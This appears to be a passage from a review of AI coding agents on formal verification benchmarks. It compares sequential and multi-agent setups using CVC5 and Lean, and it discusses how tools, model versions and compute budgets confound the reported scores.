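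WybeCoder solved 55 per cent of the problems in the Verina benchmark with 32 attempts at refinement, while the best earlier result that Gloeckle and colleagues cite for a small budget was 18 per cent. WybeCoder's best score with a larger budget was 74 per cent. Part of the improvement probably comes from newer language models, so these figures don't show how much the CVC5 solver contributed. A better test would give the same model the same number of tokens with and without it.

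Gloeckle and colleagues compared two ways of organising the language model, both with access to CVC5 and Lean. In the sequential version, an agent writes a solution, reads the errors and tries again, and up to 16 agents do this independently. In the multi-agent version, the system splits the proof into goals and sends them to agents working in parallel. An agent that judges its goal impossible can request a change to the program, and the system keeps any finished proofs that still apply.

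| Model | Sequential, up to 512 turns | Multi-agent, up to 1,024 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% |

The multi-agent version did worse for three of the four models even though it could take twice as many turns. It did better for Gemini 3 Pro, but the single agents had a smaller turn limit, so these scores alone can't establish an advantage. Turns are also a rough measure of compute, because working on one small goal may use fewer tokens per turn than working on a whole program. Gloeckle and colleagues found sequential agents particularly efficient at low budgets. On harder programs such as sorting algorithms, they saw the multi-agent version keep improving over hundreds of calls, which suggests that it may eventually overtake the sequential agents, but they describe this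 evidence as anecdotal.

A reliable checker may partly explain why independent attempts did so well. If 16 agents vote, a correct answer that only one of them finds will lose, but if Lean checks the proofs, that one success is enough and the agents have little need to persuade one another. The checker also makes a single agent stronger, so an experimenter who gives it only to the team will mistake its effect for a benefit of teamwork.

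On SMFR, one of the benchmarks in the PACE review, GPT-5 scored 48.5 per cent alone and 57.0 per cent with voting. Multi-agent systems that software had designed automatically scored between 20.2 and 63.0 per cent, at costs from $427 to $9,239. A multi-agent system with tools that human experts had built for the task scored 96.5 per cent for $555. The tools are a more likely explanation for that score than the use of several agents, because the systems that did badly also had several agents. This is a good result for designed components, but it covers only one narrow task, which the experts had to know in advance, and nobody gave the same tools to a single agent.
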